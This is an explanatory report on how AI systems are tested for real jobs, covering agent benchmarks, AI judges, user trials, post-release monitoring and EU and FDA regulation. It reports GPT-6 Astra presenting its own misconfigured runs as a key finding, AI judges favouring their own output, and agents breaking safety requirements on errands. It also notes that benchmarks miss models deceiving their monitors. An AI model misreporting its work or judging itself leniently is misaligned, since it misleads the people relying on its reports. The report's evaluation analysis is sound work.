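Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index, has tried to automate the jobs of its own staff. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers gave AI agents three tasks that staff had done, mostly his own, and the agents failed all three.

By October 2026, this had grown into a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart describe. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt without human help.

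Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements for an employee's work. But Epoch would have rejected every one of these tasks, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that the models could take over 65 percent of the work.

A model can miss the requirements that make the rest of its work usable. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader of this report would have to notice the mistake and rerun the experiment, which could take more time than the correct sections saved.

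The test also led Hong and colleagues to remove a basic chart-making task, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. But removing a task that models have mastered lowers the average score, so comparisons over time have to use only the tasks that both versions of the test share.

In November, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were nearly level on Epoch's general index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

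On two other tests of professional work, GDPx and Agents' Last Exam, the order was reversed, with GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2. The Agents' Last Exam scores aren't quite comparable. According to IBTimes UK, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. But the tests could disagree even if none of them were flawed, because they cover different work. A few tasks can produce a large gap on a test as small as Epoch's, and Epoch's tasks reflect its own tastes in charts and research. Its result is therefore a good reason for Epoch to prefer Fable, but only a weak reason for a law firm to.

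### Freelance projects and AI judges

The Remote Labor Index collects work that clients have paid for. Its 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, come from 358 freelancers and range from architecture to video animation. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

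When the index came out, the best agent had a rate of 2.5 percent. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That figure covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluators finished. If Fable had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives Fable's rate as 15.8 percent, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent.

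Part of the rise may come from better software around the models. The newer agents could operate more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each result until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable and $50 for the others. If Fable had spent its full budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $600 for the freelancers. The true figure is lower because many projects finished under budget, but the client would also have to pay someone to find the one acceptable result in six.

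Evaluating a ring design or a floor plan takes a skilled person a long time, so the index's makers built an AI judge. It opened both results in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The makers set its strictness so that its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3 percent. They then applied it to two models it had not evaluated before.

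| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.90), but it overstated the new models' rates by factors of 2.9 and 2.3. Its strictness was set using weak models, which left it too lenient on work that looks good on the surface. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file and looking around, and current agents are poor at operating such software.

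An AI judge may also be biased towards its own work. Hong found that models rated their own output above better work by people. In a Carnegie Mellon University test described by Inc. Russia, nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems, and GPT-6 Astra judged all 135 papers, including its own. It found no violations in 11 of its own papers, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Opus 5.5, but found at least one in every paper by the other six systems. Scientists who checked the verdicts always agreed about the direction of the research, but agreed about its quality only around two thirds of the time. Astra may well have written the best papers, but a different judge would have made the result more convincing.

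A deployer can correct a judge's level by having people recheck a sample. Suppose the judge passes 180 of 1,000 outputs. People examine 50 of those passes and 50 of the failures, chosen at random, and find that 20 of the passes and one of the failures deserve to pass. The estimated pass rate is then

$$0.18 \times \frac{20}{50} + 0.82 \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.088$$

or about 9 percent, half of what the judge reported. The margin of error is roughly 4 points. If people had simply marked 100 random outputs without a judge, it would have been about 5.5 points, so this judge saves some work, but not a great deal. The deployer also has to repeat the check for each new model, since the Remote Labor Index judge was accurate until the models changed.

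### Scattered files and everyday errands

Office work often means finding facts scattered across old messages. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, imitates projects that last several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data exports. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best in June 2026, but met every criterion on only 3 percent of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met half of the criteria.

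Weak models missed relevant files or produced something unusable, which a manager would notice at once. Strong models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. These errors are harder to find, and a reviewer may have to read the same files to catch them. A firm that moves to a better model may have fewer errors to correct but need more careful reviewers.

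Fable 5 cost over $31 per task, more than 800 times as much as the cheapest model. At a 3 percent success rate, that is over $1,000 for each task completed in full. Few buyers would use the model that way, and a partly finished project may be useful if a person will complete it.

ShellBench covers smaller jobs, such as handling bills, calendars and receipts, in an environment with outdated information and phishing attempts. The leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts. In about 10 percent of attempts, the agent got the main result right but broke at least one safety requirement. Agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3 percent of the time in one task, and 79.5 percent of the time in another they failed to account for a child who needed picking up from school. A deployer that marks only whether the agent finished the job would count some of these attempts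 as successes, so the marking rule should also list what the agent must not do.

### Trials with people

In all these tests, the model works alone. When a legal charity uses the model, members of the public will supply the facts and decide what to do with the answer, so the charity needs to know how well people do with the model's help.

Researchers at the University of Oxford compared language models working alone with people using them, in a randomised medical trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They asked 1,298 people to identify what might be wrong in medical scenarios and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used any source they liked. Alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the other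 group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 percent.

In these conversations, people left out symptoms, and when a model mentioned the right condition, they often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Results from medical exam questions and simulated patients did not predict these failures. Replacing a trial with simulated users is risky because a language model playing a patient tends to describe its symptoms more completely than a frightened person does.

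The trial's models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024, so its percentages don't show how well current systems would do. A newer model may prompt users for the missing symptoms or give one clear recommendation. But the old models already scored nearly perfectly at naming conditions when working alone, so a higher score on that task wouldn't show that the problem has gone away.

Trials can also show that people misjudge how much a tool helps them. In 2025 METR asked 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. A company that had surveyed them instead of timing them would have concluded that AI made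 them faster.

A follow-up with newer tools suggested that the slowdown had become a speedup. METR estimated that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI among developers from the first trial, and 4 percent less among new recruits, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR also had doubts about the data, because many developers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial understated the benefit.

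Giving everyone the same task removes that problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either improves on working without AI. It also covered a single task with an easily measured result, and the gain could be much smaller when people have to agree on what they want.

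The participants are the main expense of a trial like this. Suppose 60 percent of the charity's clients currently take the right next step, and the charity hopes the model will raise this to 70 percent. It would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement. A smaller trial could still find serious problems. If half of the first 20 people misunderstand the advice about deadlines, the charity does not need to recruit the other 700.

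### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can estimate how the next one will behave without exposing users to it. The developer takes a random sample of past conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off just before one of the old model's replies. The new model writes that reply instead, and people or an AI judge check it for a particular behaviour, such as inventing a legal precedent. The share of replies that show the behaviour is an estimate of how often it will occur after release.

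The main advantage of testing a new model on real users' messages is that the requests appear in roughly their natural proportions, including the vague and badly spelled ones that test writers seldom think of. The messages also contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, because real users wrote them. Once the model is released, the developer can compare the predicted rate with the actual one to learn how far to trust the next prediction.

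A replay is faithful for only one reply. If the new model asks a question where the old one gave an answer, nobody knows what the user would have said next. The earlier part of the conversation also contains the old model's replies, and the new one may imitate their style or mistakes. Agents are even harder to replay. A developer can't let a replayed agent send real emails, and stored web search results cover only the searches the old agent made.

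Measuring rare behaviour requires very large samples. By the same arithmetic as before, showing that something happens in fewer than one conversation in 10,000 takes about 30,000 replays without an instance. Even then, a service with a million conversations a day could still have up to 100 cases a day. A developer looking for a known problem can search old conversations for the kind of request that used to trigger it and replay those, but the resulting rate applies only to those requests, not to the whole service.

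Like all usage records, replays also miss uses that begin only after the release.

### Monitoring after release

A deployer can delay some of the risk by first running the model alongside the existing process. The model and a lawyer each review every contract, and the firm uses only the lawyer's version. This costs more than reviewing each contract once, but it tests the model on current cases without its errors harming anyone.

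After that, the firm has to keep checking, because its contracts will change and the vendor may update the model. Complaints are a poor measure, since clients can't complain about a risky clause that neither they nor the model noticed. Marking a random sample every week is better, although it detects changes slowly. Suppose a lawyer marks 50 reviews a week, the usual failure rate is 5 percent, and the firm investigates whenever there are seven or more failures. At the usual rate, seven or more will occur by chance in about 1 percent of weeks. If the failure rate doubles to 10 percent, the firm will investigate in only 23 percent of weeks, so it will take more than four weeks on average to notice.

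A busy service can use a second model to scan every reply, but most of the replies it flags may be harmless. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and the scanner catches 90 percent of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Out of 100,000 replies, it will flag 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged replies need action. The scanner can still be useful, because reading 1,089 replies is far less work than reading 100,000. But to find out how much it misses, someone has to read a random sample of the replies it did not flag.

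Replays and monitoring both require a person or a computer to read what people wrote in private. A legal charity's records describe debts, illnesses and immigration problems, and removing names may not be enough when the details of a case identify the person. The charity should ask for consent and keep only what its checks require. But if mostly untroubled clients agree, the sample will make the service look better than it is, as Meng's formula describes.

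### When a benchmark is enough

Testing a system in its actual use is slow, and the vendor may replace the model before a long trial ends. The findings are also narrow. Thousands of organisations can read the same benchmark score for free, but a trial's result applies only to the work of the organisation that ran it. Epoch's results on its 11 tasks, for example, don't help a hospital.

For many uses, though, no suitable benchmark exists. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor, a data company that sells such tests, measured how much of the economy 29 benchmarks cover. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five test questions. Five of the seven legal occupations do, compared with 12 of the 89 kinds of healthcare practitioner.

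A benchmark that closely matches the intended use can provide much of the evidence needed to choose a system. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include one on corporate law, investment banking and consulting, in which agents carry out assignments lasting several hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, each with a margin of error of almost 5 points, and Fable 5.1 scored 68.6. A law firm could reasonably shortlist the first two and ignore the difference between them.

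A benchmark may be enough for a buyer if someone will check every result, errors do little harm, and switching to another model is easy. A person choosing a model to draft birthday poems can pick any of the top-scoring models. A private test becomes more worthwhile as the harm from an unnoticed error and the amount of work the model will do increase.

A rough calculation can show whether a test is worth its cost. Suppose two models' costs per acceptable contract review differ by $15, as in the earlier example, and the firm can't tell from published scores which is cheaper for its own work. Having lawyers mark 100 reviews from each model at $40 a review costs $8,000. If the test reduces the chance of choosing the wrong model from 40 percent to 10, it saves an average of $4.50 per review. A firm with 2,000 contracts a year would save $9,000 in the first year, $1,000 more than the test cost.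 A firm with 200 contracts would save only $900, so it should choose from the published scores and have its lawyers check the first few dozen reviews closely.

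## Who tests for which use: developers, deployers and regulators

A law firm can learn how well a model reviews its contracts by having its lawyers grade a few hundred of the model's reviews, but this won't show why the model fails or whether the next version will fail in the same places. The developer could find out more about both because it has the model's parameters and training data, but it has never seen the firm's contracts. A regulator has to judge whether the same model is acceptable in thousands of firms, schools and hospitals, and it gets most of its evidence from developers and deployers.

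The law has to settle which evidence developers, deployers and regulators must each produce. The EU's AI rules base much of this division on product safety law, which starts from what a product is for.

### Judging a product by its purpose

The maker of a medical device states what the device is for, and regulators judge it against that statement. A company can sell a wristband for counting steps without clinical evidence. If it advertises the same wristband for detecting irregular heartbeats, it has to show that the wristband detects them.

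The EU's AI Act treats "high-risk" systems in much the same way. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs or scores exams as high-risk, along with AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements for that purpose.

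The assessed purpose is then the baseline for judging later changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using the tool to decide promotions as well, gives it attendance records it was never tested on, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE thinks this would probably count as a "substantial modification", which makes the retailer responsible for a new assessment.

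A baseline for each product can miss problems that arise between products. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery and a second to watch for signs of deterioration afterwards. The second system uses the first one's ratings to set its alarm thresholds. The first vendor releases an update that makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients and falls within the changes the vendor had declared in advance. The second system now receives ratings unlike those its maker tested it with, so its alarms may get worse even though the system itself hasn't changed. Each vendor's evidence is still sound for its own product, and only someone who tests the two together would notice the problem.

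### The FDA's "context of use"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further and ties the evidence to a single question. Its draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI models whose results companies use to support claims about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. One of its examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for monitoring after a dose, and the company now wants a model to pick out those who can safely go home. The guidance has seven steps:

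1. State the question of interest. Here it is which participants have a low enough risk to go without hospital monitoring.
2. Define the *context of use*, meaning what the model will do to help answer the question and what other evidence people will use alongside it.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In the example, the model alone decides who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high.
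4. Plan how to show that the model's output is trustworthy in this context, with stricter evidence for higher risks.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

If the answer at the last step is no, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model, or revise or give up the context of use. The procedure resembles the four steps of a validity argument, but its third step adds a way to decide how much evidence is enough. For example, the same model with the same error rate would need less evidence if a doctor also examined every participant before they went home.

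This works well when a company brings one model and one question to a regulator, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list the questions its customers will ask. Nonbinding US guidance for language models still begins with the purpose. In a January 2026 draft guide to automated benchmark tests, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises evaluators to define their objectives before they select a benchmark.

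### When the purpose changes

Uuk and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the draft AI Act relied on a system's purpose, but general-purpose systems have no particular purpose. Under the final Act, some duties apply to developers of general-purpose models however the models are used, while other duties depend on the use.

Suppose the law firm licenses a general assistant to review contracts, a use that is not on the Act's high-risk list. Its personnel department then builds a tool that sends applicants' CVs to the same assistant and gets back a ranked shortlist. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text of the rule on responsibilities, gives the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. CERRE concludes that a company in nearly the same situation would become the provider, even without making any technical change to the assistant.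 The firm would then need evidence about how the assistant ranks people, which its test on contracts does not provide.

It is less clear what happens if the staff rank applicants themselves but ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees. An AI agent with access to the firm's files might also start sorting applicants without anyone deciding to use it for that. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of general assistants into providers of high-risk systems. That is a real drawback, though CERRE's members include Microsoft, which sells such an assistant and supported or contributed to the work.

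Lawyers also disagree about whose intention counts. DLA Piper (2026), an international law firm, holds that the user of a general-purpose system determines its specific use and therefore defines its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) start from the provider's description of the system. If the provider presents it as suitable for nearly everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk from the start. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

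On the Commission's reading, the developer of a general assistant must either meet the requirements for recruitment, exam scoring and the other listed uses or clearly exclude those uses. Many developers will presumably exclude them. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that the original provider must give a new provider technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But a provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk has none of these duties. The law firm would then be responsible for producing the evidence without a right to the developer's help.

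The firm's one other route is Article 25, which also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model in it to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. A bank might be able to negotiate good terms, but a firm of twenty lawyers probably can't.

### What model developers owe, and when

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The Act's minimum list of information to share includes the model's intended tasks, input formats and training data, but not its test results.

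Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*, must also evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so it uses the amount of training computation as a proxy to decide which models need the most testing.

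Computing power also determines when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The threshold, discussed in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), is a third of the computing power used for the original. This is easy to check but a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a study of how people evaluate such models, reports that even light fine-tuning can override a model's safety features. A company could therefore make a model much less safe while staying far below the threshold.

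The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules but not the rules for models.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and exam scoring |
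| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that providers could follow to show that they comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested standards. It refers developers to its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting their duties, but following the Code doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

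The European Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use these powers where discussions aren't enough.

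A regulator with such access can examine things a deployer never sees, but its findings about the model still won't show whether the law firm's shortlist is fair.

### Do familiar benchmarks cover the Code's risks?

The Code of Practice requires developers of the most advanced models to always assess four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined whether well-known benchmarks provide evidence about these risks. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, the bias test BBQ and Humanity's Last Exam. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label which of the abilities and tendencies listed in the Code each question tested.

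Prandi and colleagues decided which labels were relevant to each risk and added up the questions with those labels. The last column below shows how many questions tested the ability closest to the risk.

| Risk | Questions counted | Questions on the closest ability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 3,396 | 17 (knowledge of such weapons) |
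| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 31 (offensive cyber abilities) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0 (evading human oversight) |

Manipulation accounts for 88 percent of all the questions, but only because Prandi and colleagues counted every question about false statements or social bias towards it. Most of the questions under loss of control are labelled "misalignment". These mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, so a model could answer them perfectly and still deceive the people who monitor it.

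Even the small total for weapons is probably too high. More than half of it comes from Humanity's Last Exam, because Gemini labelled 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully. That seems implausible, since the exam's makers excluded questions about weapons of mass destruction. Gemini's labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions, but only 30 of these came from the exam.

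The overall percentages depend heavily on MMLU, which supplied 115,700 questions, most of them practice questions that don't count towards a model's score. Even without the practice questions, there would be almost no questions about weapons, hacking or evading oversight.

The study therefore gives good reason not to use an MMLU score as evidence about the Code's risks. Prandi and colleagues left specialised risk tests out of their sample, so the study doesn't show that developers have no tests for those risks. Their survey of five developers found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission, Vanschoren (2025) describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature and manipulation testing as still at an early stage. Several groups are working on tests for biological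 and chemical weapons.

The number of questions in a test is a crude measure of how much it covers. An official could learn more from one long exercise in which an agent tries to break into a network than from a thousand multiple-choice questions about hacking.

### What a test of the model can tell a deployer

Early in 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. Many said it was difficult to tell from a model's test results how it would perform in a real application. One academic said that deployers in high-stakes fields should run their own tests if there wasn't an existing one relevant enough to their use, and that "there often isn't".

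The interviewees disagreed about whether this would improve. Some doubted that anyone would ever define meaningful tests and pass marks except for very specific uses. Others thought it possible with enough investment in research. The study also mentions a proposal to have developers forecast, from their own results, how a model will perform elsewhere, and then to check those forecasts. This would at least show which developers' general scores deserve some trust, but developers can't easily predict the effect of users and surroundings they know nothing about.

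One interviewee suggested using general evaluations more modestly, to help deployers decide what to test. If a developer reports that its model overlooks details in the middle of long documents, the law firm can include more sixty-page contracts in its trial. A list of known failures is more useful for this purpose than an average score. The July 2026 amendment to Article 25 requires providers to supply such a list in some cases, but when the study appeared, cooperation varied widely. One interviewee said some vendors were very open, while others refused to help because they didn't want to appear to be assisting with compliance.

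Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the models of early 2024 are long out of date. But the main difficulty applies to every generation of model, because a better model is still used in conditions its developer hasn't seen.

### Should the main burden fall on the model or the application?

Raman, Shen and colleagues argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that fairness, like safety, depends on how people use a model and is not a property of the model itself. A model trained never to produce racially discriminatory language may be useless to someone searching old property deeds for clauses that barred people of certain races from buying a house. The deployer, unlike the developer, can know which behaviour is right. Raman and colleagues therefore want deployers to do the rigorous testing, before and after release, and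 developers to disclose who uses their models and study how their training decisions affect later uses.

Other safety-critical industries offer some support for this view. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees pointed out that engineers in aviation and nuclear energy assess safety for a particular application, so they consider only the failures that could occur in it.

But no deployer can test for some of the worst harms, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack won't run a safety evaluation first. Vanschoren argues that targeted safety tests of the model can reveal dangerous tendencies that general ability scores miss, and that advanced ability alone doesn't make a model high-risk. He proposes running the most expensive tests only on models that pass a certain level of ability or that developers intend for high-risk fields. He also thinks experts should attack the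 model directly, because a fixed set of questions can't cover everything.

Cost is another argument for testing models. If 5,000 law firms each spent $8,000 on the contract test described earlier, they would spend $40 million in total, much of it finding the same faults. Small deployers may not be able to afford the test. An auditing expert told the Ada Lovelace Institute about a model that was never deployed because nobody could carry out a bias audit.

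People who want developers to do the testing and people who want deployers to do it are mostly talking about different harms. A model's ability to help design a pathogen depends largely on the model itself, so its developer should do most of the testing, and a regulator should be able to check. A firm that uses a model to shortlist job applicants has to test whether the shortlist is fair, because that depends on the job, the applicants and what the recruiter does with the ranking. Many risks depend on both the model and how it is used. For example, a developer can make a model invent fewer legal precedents, but only the law firm using it knows whether someone will check them before they reach a court.

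*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties partly by who controls a risk, who can foresee it and who benefits. By that reasoning, if the firm has a duty to test its shortlist, it should also have a right to learn what the developer already knows about the model's failures. These principles make the exception in Article 25 hard to defend, at least when a developer can see that customers are ignoring its exclusion.

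Some harms would not show up in either the developer's tests or the firm's. Suppose ten law firms use AI to screen applicants, and each firm's system wrongly rejects 3 percent of good applicants. If the firms use ten different models whose errors are unrelated, practically no good applicant is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model in the same way, it may reject the same 3 percent every time, leaving those applicants with no interviews. Each firm's test would show a 3 percent error rate in both cases. Only someone who knows which firms use which model could discover the difference, which is one reason Raman and colleagues want developers to disclose who uses their models.
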